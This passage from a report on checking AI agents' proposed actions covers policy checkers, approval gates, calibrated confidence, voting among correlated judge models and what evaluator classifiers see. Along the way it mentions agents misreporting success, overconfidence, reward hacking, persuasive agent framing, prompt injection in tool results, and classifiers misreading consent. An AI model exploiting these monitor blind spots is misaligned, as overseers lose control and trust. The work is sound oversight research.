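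Code works well for checking what the records can settle, but it is a poor substitute for reading the conversation. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, an earlier system whose code can't read the conversation. It raised GPT 5.4's success rate by 6 points but cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 72% to 58%, because it blocked too many legitimate changes. JevAct's code, which accounted for most of that system's benefit, probably worked better because it flags a violation only when the records prove one and leaves everything else to Kev.

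PolicyGuard, a separate checker, also did better than asking the agent to check itself. With GPT 5.4 in both roles and the same policy and checklist, self-checking raised success by 4 points and PolicyGuard by 12.

ToolSafe offers evidence that an agent completes more legitimate tasks when a failed check returns feedback than when it ends the task. Mou and colleagues gave a GPT-4o agent legitimate tasks in which outside material contained malicious instructions. Without protection, the agent completed 27% of the legitimate tasks. A system that ended the task when it detected an attack reduced this to 21%, while one that returned feedback raised it to 43%. Both systems used the same trained model and cut successful attacks from 56% to about 1%, although the one that ended tasks had an extra input filter. In another test, giving the agent reasons along with a safety rating, rather than the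 rating alone, reduced successful attacks from 26% to 7%.

### Rules that conflict, leave gaps or go out of date

Suppose company policy also requires the accounts team to pay every invoice by its due date, and the £48,000 is due today. Paying breaks the phone-call rule and waiting breaks the due-date rule.

ShieldAgent merges contradictory rules where it can and learns weights for the rest from examples of safe and unsafe actions. To score acting and not acting, it adds up the weights of the rules each option satisfies, raises e to that total, and scales the two results to add up to 1. It allows the action only if acting outscores not acting by a set margin. If the due-date rule has weight 1 and the phone-call rule has weight 3, paying gets e¹ and waiting gets e³, which scale to 12% and 88%, so ShieldAgent blocks the payment.

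Chen and colleagues chose weights because treating every rule as absolute can cause many false alarms. But minor rules can together outweigh an important one. If four rules of weight 1 supported paying, the payment would score 73% and could go ahead without the phone call. A company that never wants this to happen should enforce the phone-call rule absolutely instead of weighting it.

Gaps in a set of rules are harder to see than conflicts between them. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a control layer for robots and proves that no action can reach the robot without passing its checks. The proof assumes that the rules never contradict each other and cover every registered capability and active environment. It can't guarantee that the checks catch every bad action, and in the accompanying simulation 17 of 507 unauthorised actions passed.

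A system also needs a default for actions that no rule mentions. AgentSpec lets them proceed, while Qin and colleagues' design rejects any capability that nobody has registered for the current environment. Rejection is clearly the better default when a new capability sends money, but it would mostly get in the way when the capability only reads a file.

The experiments with these systems keep the policy fixed, so they don't measure what happens when it changes. JevAct's questions would stay the same until someone compiled new ones from the updated policy. PolicyGuard gives the checking model the policy's full text, which helps when the checklist is poor. Without the text, the model blocked 60% of record-changing actions, up from 44% with it, and success on tasks that required a change fell by 15 points. But if the company updated the text and not the checklist, the two would conflict and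 the model would have to follow one or the other. It would be safer to recompile the checks after every policy change and run them on logged proposals before using them.

### Where the check belongs

The check saves the most time when it runs before the evaluator sees the proposal. If the call note is missing, the software can return the invoice without involving the manager. The manager should still see which rules the software checked, because an invoice that passes the bank-details rule may still be for broken goods.

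The check also has to run after every revision. If the manager asks the agent to combine two invoices into one payment, the total may exceed a limit even though each invoice was within it. A last check just before execution is also worthwhile, since another clerk might pay the invoice while the proposal waits for approval. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* supports this arrangement by separating permission to draft a change from permission to apply it and by placing checks that the agent can't bypass ahead of any change.

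Repeating the code takes little time. AgentSpec's rules add only milliseconds, while a request to Kev-27B took about 2.7 seconds in the JevAct paper's timing. A company could run the code every time and repeat the model's questions only when the proposal or the conversation has changed. The software must also tie each approval to the exact action it executes.

### What a perfect gate proves

Qin and colleagues also tested whether their control layer enforced human approval. In a simulated workspace that robots shared with people, the agent requested medium- and high-risk actions, some with approval and some without. The layer blocked every unapproved high-risk request. Without the approval component, all of these requests went ahead.

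Software, not a person, made all of these decisions. It drew the approvals uniformly at random, as Qin and colleagues state, so an approval carried no information about whether the action was safe. If each request had an even chance of approval, the gate would approve half of the sensible requests and half of the dangerous ones and still score 100%.

The test shows that actions don't run without approval. The system still relies on the approver to judge which actions should run, and Qin and colleagues leave testing that judgment to a future study with real users. Such a study would need to include both good and bad requests and compare how often people approve each kind.

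## Turning confidence and votes into a verdict

A gate can hold an action until an evaluator approves it, but the evaluator may have little more than a number on which to base the decision. One model might report that it is 95% confident the £48,000 payment is correct. Another might approve the payment in nine runs out of ten, or four of five different models might approve it. These figures look similar, but the first is a model's own estimate, the second measures one model's consistency across runs, and the third measures agreement between models.

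### Four numbers that look alike

| Number | Where it comes from | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate that it is right | Which cases the model finds doubtful | How often it is actually right |
| Calibrated probability | A comparison of earlier figures with outcomes | How often verdicts like this one are wrong | A change in the kind of case |
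| Vote share over repeated runs | The same model judging the same proposal several times | Whether the verdict depends on chance | A mistake the model makes every time |
| Vote share over different evaluators | Several models or people judging once each | Whether the verdict depends on who judges | A mistake they all make |

A figure is calibrated if about 90% of the cases marked 90% turn out right. With enough past cases, the company can convert the other three numbers into calibrated probabilities. If a model was 95% confident in each of 400 earlier payments and 340 were correct, the company should treat its "95%" as 85%.

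A bare majority rule discards most of this information, because votes of 3 to 2 and 5 to 0 give the same verdict. It also discards the reasons for the votes. If both dissenters in a 3 to 2 vote wrote "no record of a phone call", their comment is more useful than the count.

### What each verdict is worth

Let p be the chance that the payment is wrong. Suppose paying a correct invoice today gains the company £200 (an early-payment discount, say), a wrong payment loses £48,000, and a £20 phone call settles the matter. The average value of each verdict is:

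- **approve:** 200(1 − p) − 48,000p = 200 − 48,200p
- **revise, asking for the call:** 200(1 − p) − 20 = 180 − 200p
- **veto:** 0.

Approving beats calling only if 48,000p is less than 20, so p must be below about 0.04%, or one payment in 2,400. Calling beats vetoing if p is below 90%. When p is 5%, approving is worth -£2,210, calling is worth £170 and vetoing is worth £0.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the same lower threshold in *Act or Escalate?* (2026), under which an agent should ask when its chance of error exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of the error. If the possible loss were only £480, the company could approve with a chance of error of up to about 4%. If nobody could make the call, it could approve the £48,000 payment with a chance of error of up to about 0.4%, since the only alternative would be to give up the £200.

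These sums assume that the company cares only about average gains and losses, that it can't recover any of a wrong payment, and that a veto does no harm. Above all, they assume that the call is always right. If the call confirmed one in 20 wrong accounts, its value would fall to 180 − 2,600p, and a veto would be better once p reached about 7%, instead of 90%. The threshold for approval would hardly change. An imperfect check is therefore still a good response to mild doubt, but it is a poor reason to release a payment that already looks suspicious.

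*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) allows for bad answers in the same way. A robot that has failed at a task can either try the repair that matches its diagnosis or ask a person first. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. A repair costs 1 unit, a wrong diagnosis adds 10, and a question costs 3. The robot should ask if its diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. If a question costs 6, that threshold drops to 24%, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask.

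The right threshold also depends on what might be wrong. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) assigns losses to a robot's possible mistakes: 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 for an ambiguous one, 3 for an impossible one and 1 for asking an unnecessary question. If the only doubt is about safety, the robot should act when the instruction is at least 94.7% likely to be fine. The threshold is 83.3% for ambiguity and 66.7% for feasibility. A report of 90% confidence is therefore not enough to decide whether to act unless it also identifies the kind of doubt.

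### How far to trust stated confidence

The payment requires an evaluator that can tell a 0.04% risk from a 1% risk. Stated confidence is much cruder than that, and its quality varies between models.

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. They scored the probabilities by their average squared error (the Brier score), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than the random baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worst at 0.367. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

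Agents judging their own work can be much further off. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than those made afterwards, although the difference wasn't always significant. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify rather than criticise it.

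A model's estimate of its own accuracy can be close on average but far off for particular decisions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred models' estimates from how often they escalated. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments.

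Overconfidence is easy to correct if an evaluator still reports lower confidence in doubtful cases. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* found that stated confidence was useful for ranking cases but needed recalibration before anyone could read it as a probability. In the narrower task of *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), however, the stated confidence of five of six frontier models either carried no information about which answers were right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Recalibration can't supply missing information, so a company has to test an evaluator's confidence on the kinds of cases the company handles.

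A model's internals may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models that was almost unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence. Reading the accuracy signal requires access to the model's internals, which most customers don't have.

Those customers can still change the question they ask the model. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, asking the model to look for bugs gave the best calibration. Prompting alone doesn't reliably remove overconfidence, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), though combining the model's stated confidence with repeated runs can help.

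Derner built such a combination from a ten-run vote and the model's ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky an instruction was. Household examples determined the weight of each. On other household instructions, the combination had an average loss of 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for two ways of prompting the model and an agent without a gate. In new settings, it was significantly better in only about half the comparisons, though never significantly worse. It approved none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, but it needed 11 model responses per decision instead of one.

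Derner also shows why the vote alone wasn't enough. Every 10-to-0 vote gets the same calibrated probability, however easy or hard the case, so a gate must accept all of them or none. For two of six model set-ups, that probability fell below the threshold, so a gate using only votes never carried out a clear instruction.

### Letting the model choose when to ask

Instead of using probabilities, a company could let the agent decide when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations. They told each model how reliable a hint about the case was, then let it act on its prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the hint was about 53% accurate, while GPT-5-nano did so when it was about 91% accurate. Neither model size nor model family predicted this threshold.

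Telling the models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation helped some of them. Given that ratio, they should have escalated whenever their accuracy was below 75%.

| Set-up | Qwen3.5-9B: right choices | GPT-5-mini: right choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No costs given, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs given | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

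After Qwen was trained to work through the comparison, it made the right choice almost 100% of the time, even on a type of task left out of training. But the hint contained the accuracy figure, so the model only had to copy that figure and do the arithmetic. Without the hint, it invented accuracy figures and made the right choice about 84% of the time. Ordinary code can do the arithmetic perfectly, so it makes more sense to have the model estimate the risk and the code apply the threshold.

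### Majority, unanimity and the single veto

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is a famous argument for voting. If voters judge independently and are each right more than half the time, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows. Five independent evaluators who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority 94% of the time.

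Other voting rules trade one kind of error for the other, as serial and parallel review do:

| Approvals needed out of five | Good payments approved | Bad payments approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 99.97% | 67% |
| Three (majority) | 94% | 5.8% |
| Four | 74% | 0.7% |
| Five (unanimity) | 33% | 0.03% |

If evaluators can only approve or veto, unanimity and a single-veto rule are the same. They differ when an evaluator can abstain, or when only one particular evaluator has the veto. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a single-veto design for ambiguous cases. A set of rules and a language model each judge the action, and the more severe verdict stands. If the model can't be reached, the action goes to review.

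If a single veto can block an action, the most cautious evaluator controls the outcome. This rule works well for breaches that a program can verify, such as a missing call note, but poorly for general unease, because it then blocks so many good payments.

Requiring unanimity can also change how people vote. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer modelled jurors who each have a private clue about the defendant's guilt and don't confer. When conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only if everyone else votes to convict. That would be strong evidence of guilt, so a juror whose own clue suggests innocence may vote to convict anyway. As the jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent person shrinks to zero under majority rule but not under unanimity.

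The same reasoning can apply to five evaluators who must all agree to approve a proposal. Suppose each evaluator's clue is right 80% of the time, half of proposals are bad, and approving a bad proposal is as harmful as rejecting a good one. In the model, evaluators whose clue warns against a proposal would still approve it 56% of the time. The group would approve 11% of bad proposals, compared with 0.03% if everyone followed their own clue and 5.8% under majority rule.

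Two things limit the problem for AI review. A model that doesn't know the voting rule has no reason to vote this way, so it makes sense to collect votes separately and keep the rule out of the prompt. High stakes also remove that reason. If one in 20 payments to changed accounts is wrong, four approvals and one warning leave a 0.08% chance that this payment is wrong, which is still too high to approve £48,000. An evaluator that sees a warning sign should therefore vote against the payment.

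### When evaluators share mistakes

The jury theorem needs independent voters. If each of n evaluators is right with probability a, and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the vote share is

a(1 − a)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent votes would give, namely

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Five votes with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent votes. Adding more evaluators can't raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

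This formula describes only the spread of the vote share. How often the majority is right also depends on how shared mistakes are distributed across cases. A common model, the beta-binomial, treats some cases as harder than others for every evaluator. A correlation of 0.5 in this model reduces the accuracy of the five-evaluator majority from 94% to 82%, which is barely better than the accuracy of one evaluator.

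The effect on the verdict is even larger. This table gives the chance that the payment is wrong after each possible vote, if one in 20 such payments is wrong to begin with:

| Votes to approve and reject | Independent evaluators | Best verdict | Correlation of 0.5 | Best verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0 | 0.005% | Approve | 0.5% | Revise (call) |
| 4–1 | 0.08% | Revise (call) | 2.3% | Revise (call) |
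| 3–2 | 1.3% | Revise (call) | 4.0% | Revise (call) |
| 2–3 | 17% | Revise (call) | 6.3% | Revise (call) |
| 1–4 | 77% | Revise (call) | 11% | Revise (call) |
| 0–5 | 98% | Veto | 35% | Revise (call) |

With independent evaluators, the risk after a 3–2 vote is about 250 times the risk after a 5–0 vote, although a bare-majority rule gives both the same verdict. With correlated evaluators, no vote is decisive enough to replace the phone call, because even five rejections leave a 65% chance that the payment is correct.

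### How correlated models are

Repeated runs of one model have highly correlated errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had models choose the better of two answers several times, with some randomness in their output. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models, so five runs were equivalent to about 1.0 independent votes. For MiniMax models it was 0.66 to 0.71, which made five runs equivalent to 1.3 to 1.4 votes. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one run to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Agreement among runs is therefore little evidence that a verdict is correct, though a split is still a useful warning.

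Different models are less alike, but their errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. This happened 60% of the time among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even from different companies.

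That measure doesn't carry over directly to an approve-or-reject vote, where two wrong evaluators always agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use one that does:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two evaluators who are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of yes-or-no cases if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models give to each answer.

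Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that model judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. An evaluator that resembles the proposer may therefore be too lenient, and one from another company may still be too similar.

The problem persists with newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On three other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. A company would need cases with known answers to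 find out which member was best.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and some questions were ambiguous, so a few of the errors are open to dispute. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

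A mixed panel can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled product data, combined 21 judge configurations, and the panel beat every individual judge even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel. In Kohli's panel the gap was much smaller (0.44 and 0.39), and the three most correlated pairs came from different companies, so it is better to measure the correlation than to infer it from which company made each model.

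### Judges that escalate when unsure

Instead of counting every vote equally, a system can accept the confident verdicts and pass on the rest. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, gave this idea a statistical guarantee. Their judges compared two answers from AI systems, and the aim was to agree with people at least a chosen share of the time. The method works as follows:

1. The judge compares the answers several times, each time after seeing examples of human preferences. Its confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning answer.
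2. On about 500 cases with known human preferences, the system measures how often the judge disagrees with people above each confidence level.
3. Starting with the strictest cut-off, the system lowers it for as long as a cautious upper estimate of the disagreement rate stays within the target.
4. If a new case falls below the cut-off, a stronger model judges it. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

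With a target of 85% agreement with people on real chatbot conversations, the system gave a verdict in 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When GPT-4 judged every case, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time. The cautious estimate mattered, because when the researchers chose a cut-off for GPT-4 that just met the target on the 500 cases, it met the target in only 54% of splits.

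The guarantee covers only how often accepted cases agree with people's judgments on average, and those judgments can be wrong. It also needs far more data when errors are very costly. To show with the same 90% confidence that fewer than one accepted payment in 2,400 is wrong, a company would need about 5,500 past payments above the cut-off with no errors. Few companies have changed that many suppliers' bank details and later checked every one. A policy of always phoning is therefore easier to defend than one that lets someone skip the call because of a confidence score.

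More recent versions put a decision model first because it is cheap to run and returns a probability for each answer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, accepts its high-confidence verdicts and sends the rest to a stronger language model. Jev scored 99.8% on items that 13 other judges all got right, so it rarely made mistakes that the others all avoided.

However, other judges often make the same mistakes as Jev. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch examined 84 of Jev's most confident errors in grading essays, dialogues and other text. Three language models repeated Jev's answer in 96% of their verdicts on these, about twice the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Escalation reduced costs, but with judges in the same price range it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with cut-offs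 chosen in hindsight. When several people had graded the text behind a confident error, they had usually disagreed, so some of these errors may be matters of taste.

Escalating only low-confidence cases therefore saves money and catches errors that the first judge is unsure about. It misses errors that the judges share and make confidently, because the first judge never escalates those cases.

### Using the whole range of scores

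A judge that scores a proposal from 1 to 9 also assigns a probability to each score, but most systems keep only the most likely score. For example, a judge might give one payment a 60% chance of deserving an 8 and a 40% chance of deserving a 2, and another payment a 60% chance of deserving an 8 and a 40% chance of deserving a 7. The most likely score is 8 for both payments, but the averages, weighted by probability, are 5.6 and 7.6.

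Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models, all now old, judge pairs of answers, and compared using the average mark with using the likeliest one. The average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because it produced fewer ties. Writing out reasoning before giving a mark made the judges' probabilities bunch together, and with the average, judges did better without that reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons.

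Wang and colleagues also tried a risk-averse score, which subtracts a measure of how far the marks spread below the average. In the example, the first payment's score falls from 5.6 to about 3.3, and the second's only from 7.6 to 7.2. The method added at most about half a point of accuracy on their benchmarks. For actions, putting the possible loss into the threshold, as in the payment calculation, is clearer than including it in the score.

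Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, which may be poorly calibrated even when available. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found an average calibration error of 0.27 for the probabilities a judge model assigned to its words and 0.12 for the probabilities it stated when asked. In Jung and colleagues' tests, the two kinds of probability performed about equally badly for GPT-4.

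### From a distribution to a verdict

The following rules use the spread of votes, the reasons for the votes and the possible loss. The "limit" is the cost of a check divided by the loss from a wrong action. For the payment, the limit is about 0.04%.

| What the evaluators return | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| All approve, and a source outside the shared file has confirmed the deciding facts | Approve |
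| All approve without such confirmation, but the calibrated risk is below the limit | Approve |
| All approve, and the risk is above the limit or unknown | Revise: ask for the check |
| Votes split over a fact that somebody can check | Revise: ask for the check |
| Votes split over a judgement that no check can settle | Escalate, with the votes and reasons |
| Any evaluator identifies a verified fault that the agent can fix | Revise |
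| Any evaluator identifies a verified fault that nobody can fix | Veto |
| All reject without a verified fault | Revise if a check could settle it; otherwise escalate |
| An evaluator doesn't respond, or its response is unreadable | Escalate |

The rows about verified faults override the others. JevAct's cut-offs serve a similar purpose but are deliberately lenient, so they suit airline bookings better than large payments.

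Now suppose the notice of new bank details is false, and all five evaluators rely on it. They approve 5 to 0, each with 98% confidence, and repeated runs agree. Majority, unanimity and single-veto rules would all release £48,000. Under the rules in the table, the vote leads to a phone call to the old number because nothing outside the file confirms the new account. The supplier denies the change. Nobody can fix that fault, so the manager vetoes the payment, and the company has spent £20.

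The second row is the dangerous one because a company could convince itself that a unanimous vote puts the risk below the limit. If one in 20 of these payments is wrong and each evaluator independently approves a good payment 80% of the time, the risk is below the limit only if fewer than about one in 385 wrong payments is approved by all five evaluators.

The table fails if the blind spot concerns a fact that nobody thought to check. For example, half the goods may have arrived broken, with no mention of it in the file. The evaluators approve 5 to 0, the supplier confirms the account, and the company pays in full. Rules triggered by disagreement or low confidence will never send such a case to a person. To find such errors, the company has to have somebody investigate a random sample of unanimous approvals beyond the file, for example by asking the warehouse what arrived.

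## What the evaluator must see and be able to judge

Counting votes helps only if evaluators can tell good proposals from bad ones, and if approval remains a sign of quality once an agent shapes its proposals to win approval.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Review saves work only if checking a proposal is easier than producing it. Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but checking a finished grid takes a minute. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to psychology's distinction between recalling and recognising an answer, and to computer science's distinction between finding and checking a solution. *Variation in Verification* (2025), a study of models that check other models' solutions, uses the term "verification asymmetry". In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to agents, arguing that evaluating a plan is easier than devising it and carrying it out.

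If they are right, a manager can supervise an agent that is better at the job than she is. But someone checking a sudoku already has the rules. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that comparisons between checking and producing give the checker a standard to apply, and that writing the standard is a separate task. It cites research in which models applied marking criteria well enough but wrote much worse criteria than people did. It also cites a software-testing study in which models were better at writing tests than at recognising which tests were correct.

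Checking an answer may also be no easier than producing one when the answer depends on knowledge. Someone who doesn't know when a treaty was signed may not recognise the right date either. *The Future of Facts* cites an experiment in which Qwen-2, an older open model, was no better at checking answers to a set of factual questions than at answering them.

With the £48,000 invoice, comparing the amount with the order is like checking a sudoku, but confirming the new bank account takes outside knowledge.

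### Missing context

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much an evaluator misses when it can't see the material a piece of work depends on. In one of their examples, a user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant had three passages and answered that they didn't give the cost. A judge model given only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

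Across 11 collections of claims about documents, three judge models scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The score averages the share of bad claims caught and the share of good claims left alone, so guessing gives 50%. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the best score without the source was still 18.8 points below the worst score with it.

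In a revision loop, missing context can do active harm. Kumar and colleagues had models revise 1,080 responses to instructions whose requirements, such as length and format, a program could check. Before revision, the responses met about 84% of the requirements. One round of revision changed that share as follows:

| What the model received | Change in requirements met |
| --- | --- |
| Complaints from a judge that saw only the response | −14.5 points |
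| An instruction to revise, with no complaints | +2.5 points |
| Complaints from a judge that also saw the instruction | +3.8 points |
| The program's exact list of failures | +5.9 points |

The judge without the instruction led the model to fix 90 requirements and break 331. On a smaller set, its complaints lowered the share of requirements met from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three.

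Few companies would hide the entire task from an evaluator, so a more realistic test hid only the detailed requirements. The judge was like a manager who knows what the customer asked for but has never read the company policy, and its complaints still lowered the share by 8 points. On factual questions, feedback from a judge that lacked only the source lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. An instruction to revise, without any feedback, lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, so most of the 3.7-point loss may have come from revising itself.

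Giving the judge more material doesn't always help. Showing it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, preserved 98% of its ability to find errors, with slightly more false alarms. Adding the user's question without the source made the judge worse. It flagged 54% of correct answers, compared with 20% when it saw the answer alone, possibly because it guessed its own answer to the question and compared the two. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms, and it still found almost as many errors.

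Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the criterion they had set. The measured effects are therefore a better guide than the theory behind them. For the invoice, those effects support giving the evaluator the payment policy, the order, the old bank details and the call note, and leaving out the rest of the supplier's correspondence.

### Delayed consequences

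The evaluator has to forecast some results because they haven't happened yet when it decides. In the Atari experiments, trouble was about to appear on the screen. But a payment to a thief may look normal for weeks, until the real supplier asks where the money is. When the evaluator finds out about its mistakes this late, it learns slowly.

Forecasting is hardest when the agent is better at the task than the evaluator. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A reviewer with a veto might well have blocked it. In business, an equally surprising action could be terrible, and the reviewer would have no reliable way to tell in advance whether it was terrible or brilliant.

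### What Anthropic's classifier sees

An evaluator also needs to know what the user wanted, and Anthropic chose the inputs to its auto mode classifier on that basis. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which contain the commands the agent proposes to run. The software first removes the agent's own prose and the results of earlier tool calls, such as the contents of files and web pages.

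Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier with a plausible justification. It removes tool results because they may contain hostile instructions from outside. The classifier can usually judge an action without them. For example, sending passwords to an unknown website is wrong whatever prompted the agent to do it.

The classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested because it couldn't see the requests. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons.

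A drawback of the chosen design is that if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. The same problem would arise with an account number supplied by the accounts agent. The company could solve it by having the software fetch the supplier's record directly and pass it to the evaluator without the agent's account of it.

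Anthropic's later version of the classifier receives the status of the code repository before an action that could discard unsaved work. It also receives information about whether code is going to a public or private destination. Extra context of this kind was the main reason its miss rate on artificial attacks fell.

By contrast, another evaluator in the same product, which decides whether Claude has reached a goal, sees only what Claude has put in the conversation, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). "All tests pass" is a workable goal because the test results appear there, but "Finish the project" isn't, because Claude could satisfy it with a bare assertion. A compromise is to leave the agent's prose in and warn the evaluator about it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) instructs its judge to focus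 on what a response does and not to treat the accompanying explanations as faithful.

### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that a command was dangerous because it would delete something or overwrite shared work, but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier applied that approval to the new one.

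The classifier is already instructed to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic tried further changes to the wording but found none whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A command shows what it will delete, but the scope of a casual request is harder to judge because it depends on what the person had in mind. For example, a user who says "Get the supplier paid today" wants the payment made, but hasn't authorised sending it to an account that nobody has confirmed.

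Consent is even harder to trace when one agent delegates to another. The second agent receives its task where a user's message would normally be, so everything it does can look authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task at delegation, when the task can still be compared with what the user said.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether evaluators read consent correctly. Each of its 50 scenarios pairs one operation, such as a refund, with four sets of evidence about permission. Two sets make the operation lawful and two make it forbidden, for example because the permission has expired. An evaluator that always approves or always blocks therefore gets half the cases wrong.

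Two of the eight evaluators judged all 160 test cases correctly, while another allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. The evaluators that scored well may do worse in everyday work, because the evidence about permission is much clearer in the test scenarios than in a request like "Clean up the PR".

Jing and colleagues also separated refusals from failures. With one output format, Qwen3.5-9B stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but in 58 cases only because the software couldn't read its answer. It let through 10 of the 80 lawful ones. When the software forced it to answer in a readable form, the model let through 71 lawful operations and still stopped all the forbidden ones, so a company that counted only blocked forbidden operations would have seen no difference.

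A second evaluator helped little in another of their tests, which used 1,215 requests from public access-control systems. Used alone, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request. Requiring a second approval, from OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, prevented that mistake but blocked another 171 lawful requests.

### People reading an agent's record

People who review agents often get a trace, a record of the agent's plan, actions and explanations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces with Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

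In the first, participants supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. Only three noticed that the aquarium charged different prices on different days, and they disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price, so the evaluators had no settled standard.

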